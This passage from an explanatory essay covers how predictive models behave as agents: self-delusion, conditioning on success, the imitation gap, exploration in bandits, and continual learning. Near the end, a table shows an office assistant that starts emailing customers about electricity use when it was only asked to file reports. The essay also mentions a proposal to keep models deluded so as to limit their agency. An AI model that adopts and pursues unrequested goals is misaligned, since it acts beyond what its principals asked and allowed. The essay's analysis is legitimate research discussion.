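Ortega and colleagues also describe a training method that removes the bias, called *counterfactual teaching*. The learner chooses an action, and that action is carried out. An expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what he would have done in the same situation, and the learner's loss depends on the probability it gave to the expert's action. Because the learner chose the earlier actions in each game itself, they contain no information about the hidden fact beyond what it had already observed. A learner that minimizes the loss will therefore give them no weight as evidence.

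For the firm, this means sending the technician along with the arm to say at every step what he would do next, given the state the arm has left the machine in. His old notes can't replace him, because once the arm departs from a note, the rest of that note describes the results of an action the arm didn't take. The firm could switch to a note in which the technician did what the arm did, but that note may come from a house with a different fault. Ortega and colleagues call learning from such a record alone an open problem.

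Prompting a model for a successful outcome can introduce the same error. If the firm heads each new note "fixed in ten minutes, no parts needed", the model will give more probability to minor faults, because that heading accompanied minor faults in the record. But writing the heading doesn't change what is wrong with the heat pump. Ortega and colleagues warn that conditioning on a goal can also produce a delusion, because choosing the goal is an action. The prompt "White wins" avoids the error because both chess players see the whole board.

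### Three cards

Asking for success can also go wrong when no facts are hidden. Douglas and colleagues show this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, so playing them is the best plan. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows. Starting with a diamond and playing a heart later loses.

Suppose the recorded players choose every card at random, so each of the eight sequences has a probability of 1/8. Three diamonds contribute 1/8 to the chance of winning. The four sequences that start with a heart contribute 4/8 × 1/2 = 1/4. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is therefore

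P(diamond first | win) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/4) = 1/3

This is a correct prediction about the recorded players. Two thirds of the winners did start with a heart, because most of those who started with a diamond played a wrong card later. But the prediction misleads an agent that consults the model before every card. After one diamond, the only winning sequence continues with two more, so the model conditioned on winning would play both with certainty. The agent should therefore start with a diamond, but it starts with a heart two times out of three. It chooses its first card as if the average recorded player were going to choose the other two. Douglas and colleagues call this *predictor-policy incoherence*.

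Such an agent is too cautious, since it avoids plans that need several good moves in a row. The effect is strongest when the record contains a few excellent players among many poor ones who begin in the same way. Suppose the firm adds its apprentices' notes to the technician's. Brazing a leaking pipe fixes the leak permanently if every step goes right, but the apprentices usually botch it. Topping up the refrigerant keeps the machine running for a month about half the time. If the firm asks the model for the actions that usually preceded a machine still running after a month, the model will tend to top up the refrigerant, even if it could predict every step of the technician's brazing.

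Douglas and colleagues suggest that incoherence may partly explain why language models need careful prompts to perform well. A prompt that establishes the writer as an expert changes which player the model expects to make the later moves. They don't test this explanation on language models.

### Retraining on the model's own wins

The remedy they study is to let the agent play, keep the games it wins, train the model on them, and repeat. They don't print the resulting probabilities for the card game, but these follow from their update rule:

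| Player | Probability of a diamond first | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded random players | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Model conditioned on winning | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| After one round of retraining | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| After two rounds | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| After three rounds | 4/5 | 9/10 |

Conditioning on a win immediately corrects the agent's second and third cards after a diamond, but it also makes the agent less likely to start with a diamond, which is the better first card. In the agent's own games, starting with a diamond then wins every time, while starting with a heart wins only half the time. Each round of retraining therefore doubles the odds of starting with a diamond, from 1:2 to 1:1, 2:1 and 4:1.

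Douglas and colleagues prove a general theorem. It applies to games with a finite number of states, actions and moves, in which the player sees the current state and receives a reward of 0 or 1 at the end. The initial policy must have *full support*, which means that it gives every action in every state a probability above zero. Let G be the operation that turns a policy into its own winning play:

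G(π)(a | s) = P(action a in state s | the player follows π and wins)

If we start with a policy π₀ and apply G repeatedly, the policies converge to an optimal policy. The KL divergence of the k-th policy from this optimal policy goes to zero as k grows.

The proof works backwards from the end of the game. When only one move is left, Bayes' rule gives

πₖ(a) ∝ π₀(a) × P(win | a)ᵏ

If one action wins 90% of the time and another wins 60%, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better one by 1.5, so the worse one eventually disappears. Once the last moves are nearly optimal, other people's blunders no longer affect the chance of winning after each earlier move. The same argument then applies to the move before.

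Full support is a strong assumption. If nobody in the record started with a diamond, and the model gives that move a probability of zero, no amount of retraining will raise it. The theorem also concerns exact probabilities, whereas a developer trains on a limited number of games. If a plan needs 20 correct choices in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, the plan succeeds in about one game in a million, so ten thousand games will probably contain no example to learn from. The theorem sets no limit on how many rounds or games might be needed.

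Training a predictor on games it has played itself can correct self-delusion. In the game with the boxes, the predictor's choice is independent of where the prize is, so "box 1, frog" turns up in its games as often as "box 1, prize", and a model trained on them learns the correct probability of 1/2. Douglas and colleagues show that this holds more generally if the hidden facts vary independently of the model's choices and the model sees the real results. But the training games have to include the losses. If the developer kept only the wins, every game would again end with a prize, and the delusion would remain.

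A model can't correct its delusions by reading its own output, either. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a model's text is added to the training data and treated like any other text, retraining on it only confirms the delusions. In the game with the boxes, the correction comes from finding the frog, not from the model's own output.

### Padlocks and tic-tac-toe

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on two small games. In the first, a player opens a padlock by setting its 15 two-position switches to match a secret code, flipping one switch per turn. Ten digits of the code are the same in every game and five vary at random. The recorded experts know the whole code, so they never need more than 15 flips. A model can learn the ten fixed digits from their games but not the other five. It also learns that once an expert has flipped the last switches, the lock is open.

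They trained a small transformer on the experts' games, let it play, labelled the games it failed, and trained it on the results. They measured delusion as the KL divergence between the model's probability that the lock would open and the true probability. This divergence fell from 1.386 to 0.177. The first figure is the natural logarithm of 4, the score of a model that is certain of success when the true chance is one in four.

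Retraining corrected the model's forecasts but raised the share of locks it opened only from 16.3% to 17.1%. The unrounded percentages fit 1,667 and 1,746 successes in 10,240 games. If that is how many games there were, the difference could be due to chance. A player who sets the ten known switches correctly and then flips each of the others once will try six of the 32 possible combinations and open the lock 19% of the time. Douglas and colleagues say that retraining allows the model to choose better strategies, such as trying more combinations, but the results show little sign of this. Learning from experts still helped despite the delusion, since a model trained on random flips instead opened only 0.05% of locks.

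For tic-tac-toe, they trained another transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on victory and let it play against an opponent that moved at random. They then retrained it twice, each time on 10,000 of its own games in which it moved first. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Model conditioned on victory | Score when moving first | Measured incoherence |
|---|---|---|
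| Before retraining | 0.71 | 4.48 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 4.05 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 4.63 |

The score improved, mostly in the first round. It also rose from 0.62 to 0.68 when the model moved second, a position that the retraining games didn't include. After one round, the model scored 0.73 *without* being conditioned on victory, almost the same as its earlier score with the condition. The theory predicts this, because each round should make the model's ordinary play match its previous winning play.

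The incoherence measure, which is the KL divergence between the model's play with and without the condition, ended slightly higher than it began. This doesn't contradict the theorem. Under the theorem, the measure only has to vanish in the limit, and even in the card game the first card's contribution to it rises from 0.057 to 0.059 before it starts to fall. But the experiment doesn't show that retraining makes the model more coherent. A score of 0.83 is also far from optimal, since a perfect player who moves first would beat a random opponent nearly every time.

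Douglas and colleagues end with the idea of deliberately keeping both faults to limit what a powerful model could do as an agent. A developer might choose training data that makes the model wrong about what it controls, or about which long plans it could complete. The developer would then have to avoid retraining the model on results, at least for those tasks, because such retraining tends to remove the faults.

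### Text and what its writers knew

People who write text rely on facts, intentions and circumstances that they don't put on the page. Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, states when this does no harm to a predictor. The text so far has to be a *sufficient statistic*, which means that someone who has read it would predict the next word no better if they also knew the writer's circumstances. In symbols, with X for words and Z for circumstances,

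I(next X; Z | all X so far) = 0

I is the *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing Z would lower the best possible log loss. If this amount isn't zero, even an ideal predictor of text may be a poor guide to the actual situation.

Corielli demonstrates this with a string of zeros and ones that comes either from a source that strictly alternates or from a fair coin. Suppose the coin has happened to alternate for a while, and an ideal predictor assigns the alternating source a probability of 0.8. It then assigns the next alternation a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.9, although the correct probability is 0.5. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would lower the 0.9 to 0.75. But if the source does alternate, this raises the error rate from 10% to 25%, and it doesn't help the predictor identify the source.

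An outside signal, such as a search result or a measurement, could help. A signal indicating a coin makes the coin the more probable source only if the signal's reliability is above 0.8, the probability that the predictor had assigned to the wrong source based on the text. The predictor must also have learned what such signals mean. Corielli considers programming a favourable case, because code, tests and error messages put many of the relevant circumstances into text.

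This error is less specific to language models than the paper suggests. Any forecaster who had seen only the digits would also give 0.9, which would be right on average over all the strings that look like this one. The predictor in this example also never acts. The example shows a bad guess caused by missing information, whereas self-delusion is the mistake of treating one's own guess as evidence.

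### Invented facts

Language models sometimes make up a fact and then continue as if it were true. Douglas and colleagues imagine asking a model who wrote a research paper when the model lacks that information. It outputs "Maxwell" as a guess, and the name becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next words. In the training text, people who named a paper's author had usually seen the name on the paper. The model therefore continues as if the writer knew that Maxwell was the author, and may discuss Maxwell's other work. Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined fast-food assistant that says the menu is cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it is tacos, and says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question.

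Self-delusion explains at most why the model repeats the wrong name in such an error. It doesn't explain why the model produced a name in the first place instead of "I don't know." The repetition may also have another explanation. People who get a name wrong usually stick to it for the rest of the page, so a good predictor would repeat "Maxwell" even if it assigned a low probability to Maxwell being the author.

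One could distinguish these explanations by asking the model how likely a library catalogue is to list Maxwell as the author. If the model is only being consistent, having written the name shouldn't change its answer much. If it is treating the name it wrote as evidence, the probability it gives should rise about as much as if a librarian had supplied the name.

Today's chatbots may be less prone to self-delusion than base models. Douglas and colleagues expect both faults to fade as a model trains further on its own outputs. Chat software also marks which words came from the user and which from the model. Ortega and colleagues argue that a model needs this distinction because a word it reads and the same word when it writes it are effectively different symbols. The markers show the model which words are its own, but only training can teach it to give those words less weight.

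*Shaking the foundations* and the padlock experiment don't settle how much of the problem remains in large models, and more recent tests address it only indirectly. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes an experiment that resembles the case of the invented author. A language model in the role of an "evil mathematician" makes up a false theorem or definition that looks useful for the problem. The experiment inserts this statement into the written reasoning of the model under test, phrased in the first person with an opening such as "I remember that". Another version inserts the start of a train of thought on an unrelated topic, to compare the effect of a false premise with that of a distraction.

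*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measured how often one inserted sentence changed a model's move in a grid task. The experimenters interrupted the model's reasoning at 240 points, added a sentence in which the model appeared to look at the grid again and decide that its second choice was correct, and then made it act at once. They analysed the 201 cases in which this second choice differed from the move the model had eventually made without the interruption. The sentence switched the model's choice every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and still did so in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or more. Comparisons with a neutral sentence and one that supported the model's first choice indicated that the sentence's content mattered more than the addition of text.

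So an unsupported claim can redirect a model that was nearly certain, simply by appearing in its own reasoning. Self-delusion would look like this, but following one's own notes isn't always a mistake. In the game with the boxes, the predictor's choice is random and contains no information about the prize. But when a model calculates in its written reasoning that a heat pump is 340 grams short of refrigerant, the figure is informative and the model should use it. In the grid experiment, the added sentence claimed to report a second look that never took place, and the model had to act at once, with no chance to check. A more direct test would present the same sentence in one run as the model's own and in another as the report of someone who had examined the grid. If both had the same effect even when the model had done nothing to check the claim, it would be treating its own words like the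 testimony of an informed person.

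## Exploring and learning during a task

An agent that lacks a fact can sometimes get it through *exploration*, which means acting to gain information that improves later choices. For example, when the compressor hums, the arm could measure the resistance of the motor winding before it replaces anything. The measurement takes ten minutes and repairs nothing, so it is worth making only if the result might change what the arm does next.

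Agents also learn as a side effect of trying to complete a task. If the arm replaces the capacitor because that is the most likely fix, and the compressor still only hums, the arm now has evidence that the fault lies elsewhere. The arm measures the winding, by contrast, only to gain information. This takes time, and the arm would have no reason to do it if it already knew the answer. A predictor can fairly easily come to learn as a side effect of its actions, but whether it acts specifically to gain information depends much more on who wrote the record.

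### Four boxes

A small change to the game with the prize and the frog lets the player buy information. One of four boxes now holds a prize worth 10, and opening any other box costs 10. The player must open one box, but may first pay 1 to peek and learn where the prize is.

| Player | Average result |
|---|---|
| Expert who knows where the prize is | 10 |
| Player who peeks first | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Player who opens a box at random | 1/4 × 10 − 3/4 × 10 = −5 |

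The expert never peeks, because peeking would lower his score and tell him only what he already knows. His log therefore contains only entries like "box 3, prize". The best predictor of this log gives each box a probability of 1/4 and peeking zero, for a log loss of 1.39 per game. A predictor that gave peeking a 10% probability would have a loss of 1.49. Training on the log therefore penalizes predicting peeking, the action an uninformed player most needs, and an agent that acts on the best predictions averages −5.

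Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, study what happens when a teacher acts on information that the student can't see. They call the resulting difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. If the student can represent any policy based on its own observations and imitates as well as possible, they prove that

student(a | o) = average of teacher(a | s) over the situations s in which the student observes o

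The teacher opens box 1 with probability 1 in the first of the four arrangements and 0 in the other three, so the average is 1/4. It never peeks in any of them, so the average for peeking is 0. A longer log or a larger model doesn't change these averages.

In an example from Weihs and colleagues, a player chooses among four doors. The first opens with a code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their order changes from game to game. The code never changes, so a player can discover it by trial and error over many games and should then always use the first door. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and opens it. A student who imitates the teacher without this knowledge picks one of those three doors at random and averages −2/3. Further training on rewards may not help, because the student would have to unlearn this habit and then guess the code.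 If the code has ten digits, a random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being right. Weihs and colleagues conclude that, in this game, training on rewards works better without imitation first.

In another of their examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and has to find a goal at one end, say ten steps away. It can see only one step ahead, so it should walk in one direction until it sees the end, and turn round if the goal isn't there. This takes 19 steps on average. The teacher sees the whole corridor and walks straight to the goal. If the teacher labels positions all along the corridor with the correct move, the student learns to step left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. By the usual formula for a random walk, it needs 91 steps on average to reach the goal.

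If the student instead learned only from the teacher's walks and could see its own earlier moves, self-delusion would make it continue in whichever direction it first stepped. Half the time it would reach an end with no goal, which never happens in the teacher's walks.

Weihs and colleagues narrow the gap by training a second network to predict the teacher's action from what the student sees. Where this network succeeds, the student mostly imitates, and where it fails, the student mostly learns from rewards. In tests on thirteen tasks, the method did better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone or fixed combinations of the two. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) describes a method for when the learner can't observe rewards during training. It requires a prior estimate of the penalty for exploring. Both methods add information that the demonstrations don't contain.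 In the game with the boxes, that information would be either the results of the learner's own games or a rough estimate of the penalty for peeking.

### Imitating someone who is still learning

The expert's log is an extreme case, because he knew the answer before every game. The heat pump technician arrives at most houses without knowing the fault, so his notes record many tests. Log loss favours exploration when the record contains it. If a log of the box game came from uninformed players, 60% of whom peeked, the best predictor would give peeking a probability of 60%. An agent that sampled its actions from those predictions would average 0.6 × 9 − 0.4 × 5 = 3.4.

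Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested whether a predictor can learn an entire process of trial and error this way. They ran reinforcement learning algorithms on many small tasks and saved each algorithm's history, from its first attempts until it had mastered the task. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action in these histories. The algorithm improves over the course of a history, so predicting its next action well requires working out how much it has learned so far and how it will improve next. For comparison, they trained an identical transformer only on the actions of experts that had already mastered the tasks.

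One task is set in a "dark room", a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal. The player is given its own position and a reward when it reaches the goal. In a new room, the transformer trained on learning histories searched for the goal, found it and used what it had found in later attempts. Its weights were frozen, so the improvement came entirely from the growing record in its input. Researchers call this *in-context reinforcement learning*. The transformer trained on experts failed to explore in most of the environments. When Laskin and colleagues started both models with a record of mediocre play, the expert-trained one stayed at about that level, while the other improved until it was nearly optimal.

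The model also did well on tasks that were not in its training data. In a version of the room with an invisible key and an invisible door, the key and door can be placed in 6,561 combinations of positions. The training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them, but the model played nearly optimally on the rest. In a slot-machine game with ten arms, the better arms were usually odd-numbered during training and even-numbered in the test. The model did almost as well in the test as the algorithm it had imitated.

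In the dark rooms, the model became a nearly optimal learner only when its input covered two to four whole attempts. An input that covers less than one attempt contains no improvement for the model to continue.

### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone could become a scientist just by reading about earlier experiments. In their simplest game, five variables, A to E, affect each other through links that change from game to game. The player has five moves to experiment and must then make a given variable as large as possible. The expert in the recorded games sets each variable in turn, works out the links from the results, and uses them to choose what to do next.

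The training data excluded every game in which D affects E, even indirectly. The model still earned close to the highest possible reward when tested on games in which D was the strongest influence on E. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched any of four simpler rules, two of which used only correlations. In a game with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the model learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination.

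The computer scientist Judea Pearl had argued that a system that only fits observed data can't reason about actions or experiments, whatever property of the data it optimizes. Lampinen and colleagues reply that the results of an experiment are still experimental results when somebody else reads them. Reading was enough for their model to learn a strategy for discovering links, but it had to carry out experiments itself during the test to discover new ones.

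They also tried this with Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion parameters. Objects in the game differ in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determines which object earns the reward. The player can change an object's features to test a property. The prompt contained four worked games in which the reward depended on only two of the three properties, and in the test it depended on the third. Chinchilla extended the strategy to the third property only if the worked games included explanations or written reasoning. It had considerable help, since it chose its experiments from a list and the researchers had selected example games that worked well for the other two properties.

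In all these experiments, the recorded expert began without knowing the answer. The imitation gap therefore comes from flaws in particular records. It may still be common, because people often publish a solution without the search that led to it. If the technician tests six parts but notes only the one he replaced, his note looks like the log of the expert who knew where the prize was.

### Exploring by sampling a guess

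A predictor can learn to explore even when every training example includes the right answer. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) built training examples that each contained a log of interactions with a task, a current situation, and the best action in that situation. They trained a transformer, which they named the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, to predict the best action from the log and the situation. In a new task, the transformer starts with an empty log, samples an action from its predictions, adds the results to the log and repeats.

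On slot machines with five arms, the transformer matched standard algorithms designed to explore. In a dark room of ten by ten squares, Lee and colleagues gave it logs of random wandering that had earned an average reward of 1.1, and it earned 61.5. It could also learn faster than the algorithm that had produced its training logs. When the arms' payouts followed a hidden pattern, the transformer exploited the pattern, although the logs came from a version of Thompson sampling that ignored it.

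Lee and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model is doing *posterior sampling*, which extends Thompson sampling to tasks with several moves. Instead of a hypothesis about the best arm, the model draws a hypothesis about the whole task, and *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) points out that it does so implicitly. In a game with one move, where each possible task τ has one best action, this amounts to

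P(model picks a | log) = sum of P(τ | log) over the tasks τ in which a is best

The model explores because its predictions are uncertain. If it gives three arms each a 1/3 chance of being the best, it will soon try all of them, and the results will narrow its predictions. This only works if the model samples its actions from those predictions. The low temperature that allowed chess models to play better than the players they learned from would make this model settle too early on the arm it rates most likely to be best. Lee and colleagues therefore sample while the model can still learn from its actions, and take the most probable action when it works from a fixed log.

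Lee and colleagues' proof assumes that the model fits its training data exactly and that the actions in the training logs depend only on what the logs already show. If experts who knew the answer had produced the logs, the model would be prone to self-delusion. Training also requires knowing the best action in every task, although the researchers found that actions from another trained agent did almost as well.

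### Why posterior sampling would not peek

In the game with four boxes, posterior sampling draws a possible location for the prize, say box 2, and takes the action that would be best if the prize were there. That action is to open box 2, which would earn 10, while peeking first would earn 9. The same holds for every location, so peeking is best only for a player who doesn't know where the prize is. Posterior sampling always chooses an action as if the location were known, so it never peeks. It opens a box at random and averages −5, the same as the imitator.

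Posterior sampling can still learn incidentally from the boxes it opens. If the prize stays in the same box for ten rounds, it opens an average of 1.5 wrong boxes before it finds the prize, then collects the prize in every remaining round. Its average total is 8.5 × 10 − 1.5 × 10 = 70. A player who peeks once at the beginning gets 99.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes a starker case. One of k actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. An extra action gives at most 1/2, but the exact amount identifies the action that gives 1. Thompson sampling never takes the extra action, because that action is certain not to be the best. With k = 100, it tries 49.5 wrong actions on average before it finds the right one, while an ideal player takes the extra action once and then knows which one is right.

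Some algorithms choose actions partly for the information they provide. *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) defines an action's information gain as the mutual information between its outcome and the identity of the best action. At the start of the box game, peeking gains 1.39 nats and opening a box gains 0.56. Peeking reduces earnings by 1, while opening a random box earns 15 less on average than the expert does. An algorithm that weighs these losses against the information gain would therefore peek. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) reports that such algorithms often outperform Thompson sampling, sometimes dramatically, on problems where thoughtful information-seeking helps.

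A predictor could learn to peek by imitating such an algorithm. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) treats the Decision-Pretrained Transformer as one case of a general scheme in which one algorithm gathers the logs and another supplies the actions for the model to predict. The model learns posterior sampling if the second algorithm is given the answer, but it learns to peek if that algorithm is given only the log and peeks when this is worthwhile.

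### Slot machines described in words

The transformers in these experiments trained on tasks chosen to make exploration learnable. Internet text isn't arranged for this purpose, so whether language models explore is a separate question. Researchers usually test it with *bandits*, games like the slot machine with several arms.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) described such a game in the prompt, listed the earlier choices and rewards, and asked the model for its next choice. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with many versions of the prompt. In the only combination that explored satisfactorily, GPT-4 reasoned in writing before it chose and received a summary prepared outside the model instead of the raw history. GPT-4 did not explore robustly when it reasoned from the raw history.

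A summary might give "arm 3: 12 pulls, 7 payouts" instead of listing every pull. In a simple bandit, these counts contain everything relevant in the history. But someone must first decide what to count, which is much harder when the task is to repair an unfamiliar machine. Krishnamurthy and colleagues warn that such a summary may not be possible in more complex settings.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) identifies three ways in which language models choose badly in such games, including *frequency bias* and *greediness*. Suppose a model has pulled arm 1 eight times for two payouts and arm 2 twice for one payout, and has never tried arm 3. Frequency bias would lead it to pull arm 1, the most frequent choice so far. Greediness would lead it to pull arm 2, which has the best average so far. A player with many pulls left should try arm 3. The Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters avoided frequency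 bias but was very greedy. The paper suggests that frequency bias comes from pretraining. This is plausible because someone who has done the same thing eight times in a text will probably do it again, so "arm 1" may be a good prediction of the text even when pulling that arm is a bad choice.

The third fault is a *knowing-doing gap*. The experimenters asked the same Gemma model to write out a standard exploration algorithm, calculate the values it requires, and then act on them. The algorithm is called UCB, for *upper confidence bound*. A common version scores each arm by

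average payout + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of pulls so far and n is the number of pulls of that arm. The second term is a bonus for arms that the player has rarely tried. For example, if arm A has paid 0.60 on average over 50 pulls and arm B has paid 0.50 over 5, A scores 1.00 and B scores 1.77, so the algorithm pulls B. A model that writes down both scores correctly and then pulls A has a knowing-doing gap. The test is useful because it separates a failure to act on a calculation from an inability to do it. Bandit scores alone can't distinguish the two.

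Language models may also misjudge what they have already tried. *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* (2024) reports that they judge an option partly by comparing it with the options offered alongside it. An option that paid out 40% of the time next to one that paid out 20% can then look better than an option that paid out 60% next to one that paid out 80%. This does harm only when the model has to choose between the 40% option and the 60% option. In earlier work, telling models to estimate the expected payoffs before choosing almost eliminated the bias, so the problem is at least partly in how models use information they already have.

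*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) tests more recent models, up to GPT-5.2, on exploitation and exploration separately. To test exploitation, the experimenters gave a model a history of situations, actions and rewards and asked for the best action in a new situation. The models did this well on small tasks but worse on moderately sized ones. To test exploration, the experimenters used games in which the possible actions are pieces of text, so there are far too many to try them all. A model used its general knowledge to suggest a short list of promising actions, and an ordinary bandit algorithm decided how often to try each one. This worked far better than a comparison method without a language model.

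These results don't isolate the effect of prediction, because most of the models were also trained further as chat assistants. However, *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners* gives preliminary evidence that the biases it reports can appear without such training. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, so the results may understate what current systems can do. Bandits are easy in one respect, because the player knows from the start which actions exist and what counts as success, unlike in ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions.

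### Can imitation teach continual learning?

In all these experiments, what a model learned lasted for one task at most. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that imitation can't teach *continual learning*, which for him includes forming new concepts as well as remembering new facts. Someone who spends twenty years in a profession builds concepts that depend on ones they formed earlier. Byrnes thinks no set of notes could give a beginner the same understanding without years of learning.

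Byrnes imagines a transformer that learns to predict the moves of a deep Q-network, a program that is teaching itself an Atari game. The Q-network improves over a million steps by adjusting its weights according to the results of its moves. The developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play. Byrnes asks whether it would keep improving for another ten million moves and discover strategies that the Q-network had never used. He expects that it wouldn't, because it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes with fixed weights, using only its *activations*, the temporary values it computes as it reads.

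Byrnes doesn't attribute this to log loss, because he accepts that an ideal predictor that considered every possible program would eventually find the Q-network's learning rule and use it to keep improving. Actual training searches only the computations that a transformer can perform. He also accepts that a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but he denies that it can imitate the learning in between, at least in a way that would extend to years of work in an entirely new field.

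Byrnes thinks researchers have misread experiments like Algorithm Distillation, which looks like a counterexample. A model trained on many learners' searches of dark rooms may simply learn how to solve dark rooms. Laskin and colleagues saved histories that ran until the original algorithm had mastered its task, so their transformer's training data included excellent play. The transformer learned new rooms from less experience than the original algorithm needed, but its final performance was slightly lower. The experiment showed that a predictor can learn to search, which refutes the claim that prediction can't produce exploration, but it didn't show that a predictor can keep improving beyond anything in its training data. One could test this by cutting off every training history halfway and checking whether the model improves beyond the performance reached by then.

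The argument also depends on a transformer's limited *serial depth*, the number of computing steps that can build on each other. A transformer passes each word through a fixed number of layers, and information moves only from lower layers to higher ones within a pass. Learning usually proceeds by corrections, each depending on the one before. One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that a transformer with D layers can therefore imitate at most about D successive corrections in one pass, however long its input is. Byrnes agrees that a model can imitate a few corrections.

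Byrnes illustrates the limit with a thought experiment. Developers remove all linear algebra from a model's training text, along with everything that depends on it, and then put several linear algebra textbooks into its prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books or develop the subject further, though nobody has run the experiment. To understand eigenvectors, a reader must first understand matrices and then matrix multiplication. A student can spend weeks on each idea, and her brain changes as she learns it, but the model has to work through all of these ideas, from first to last, every time it produces a word.

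The main reply is that serial depth does not limit a model that can write. Each word the model writes becomes input to its lowest layer, so a model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 words can perform up to a million steps in sequence. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to how it reads, and use that explanation to learn about eigenvectors. The activations stored for the explanation would then influence later words much as changed weights would.

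Byrnes answers that notes only give the model more textbook material to read, and it reads them with the same weights each time. He doesn't believe that any text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that has never encountered a matrix. The disagreement is therefore about whether a frozen model can write notes that make a new concept immediately usable. The researcher who defended written notes conceded that current models are bad at this and that training on prediction may not teach it. He thought training on outcomes could teach it, but inefficiently.

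The firm's model could certainly do this on a small scale. It might notice that ice builds up on a heat pump over several cold nights, call the total the "frost debt", and write down how to calculate it. It could then use the frost debt in a diagnosis without deriving it again. But it already understood ice, nights and addition, so we can't tell from this example whether notes would still work if the model had to build ten new concepts on top of each other, none of them familiar from training.

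Another reply is that jobs require new concepts less often than Byrnes suggests. Someone objected that ten years ago, the same argument would have seemed to rule out AI doing programming tasks that take a person eight hours and require learning an unfamiliar body of code. Byrnes doesn't count this as learning for a language model, because a programmer who had read billions of lines of code could do such tasks by recombining what she already knew. He may be right, but then his claim is hard to test by performance alone, since any success can be described as recombination. The claim also matters less in practice, because most jobs consist of work somebody has done before. The defender of written notes thought that even AI research might need few new concepts, at least for now.

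Other readers objected that the argument applies to transformers rather than to imitation in general, because a network with a large internal state that it could rewrite as it ran would not have the same limit on depth. Byrnes agrees that such a network could in principle imitate another learning algorithm, but doubts that training would find a practical way to do it. He also applies his conclusion to models trained on outcomes, if their weights are frozen afterwards. His argument is therefore mainly about frozen weights, and it gives no particular reason to think that prediction is worse than other kinds of training.

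*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares present systems to a patient with anterograde amnesia, who remembers the distant past and can follow a conversation but forms no new memories. Developers compensate with a harness that retrieves documents, keeps files of instructions and summarises the conversation when it grows too long. One method trains a model to handle a subtask separately and keep only a summary of the result, which reduces the text it needs in its context by a factor of ten. The essay describes it as plausible that such aids will be enough for any practical purpose, but also gives a reason for doubt similar to Byrnes's, which is that learning from context probably recombines ideas the model already has.

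The same essay describes systems that change some of their weights during use. Titans, from Google, adds a small memory network that updates itself when the input is surprising. Hope, a later design from the same researchers, updates different parts of the model at different rates. In a test of Hope's memory system, a model had to learn Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with little written material, one after the other from its input. An ordinary model lost the first language when it went on to the second. With three levels of memory, the model translated the first almost as well as if it had learned only that language. The largest Titans and Hope models were small for language models, with 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters respectively. Such systems would also be expensive to operate, because each user's copy would gradually acquire different weights.

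Byrnes expects real continual learning to come from some algorithm that changes weights, but he doesn't think every such algorithm qualifies. When a reader mentioned a technique that turns a document directly into a small set of extra weights, he replied that it still didn't build new knowledge.

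## Adopting goals

In the games with boxes, slot machines and dark rooms, someone had already decided what counted as success. People at work often decide this for themselves. A bookkeeper who notices that customers misread their bills may set out to redesign the bills, although nobody asked her to. This is *goal initiation*, which means adopting an objective that neither the instructions nor the context specifies. People easily confuse it with inferring what somebody wants, setting subgoals and volunteering help.

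### One assistant in four situations

Suppose the heat pump firm also uses a language model in its office, where the model can read the files, send emails and order parts.

| | Situation | What the assistant does | What would make this pointless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a goal | The manager forwards a customer's complaint and adds only "again!" | Books a repair | The manager wanted to offer a refund |
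| Setting a subgoal | The manager wants a technician to fit a new fan on Tuesday, but the firm has none in stock | Orders a fan | A technician finds a spare in the van |
| Volunteering help | The manager says that Thursday's schedule is finished | Warns her that the council is closing a bridge on the route | The manager has already cancelled Thursday's visits |
| Goal initiation | The manager asks the assistant to file the service reports, which show that many customers heat empty rooms | Starts emailing customers about saving electricity | The customers stop wasting electricity |

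The repair, the fan and the warning all serve something the manager wants. If she stops wanting it or gets it another way, the assistant has no reason to act. The emails about electricity would serve a purpose even if she had no interest in them.

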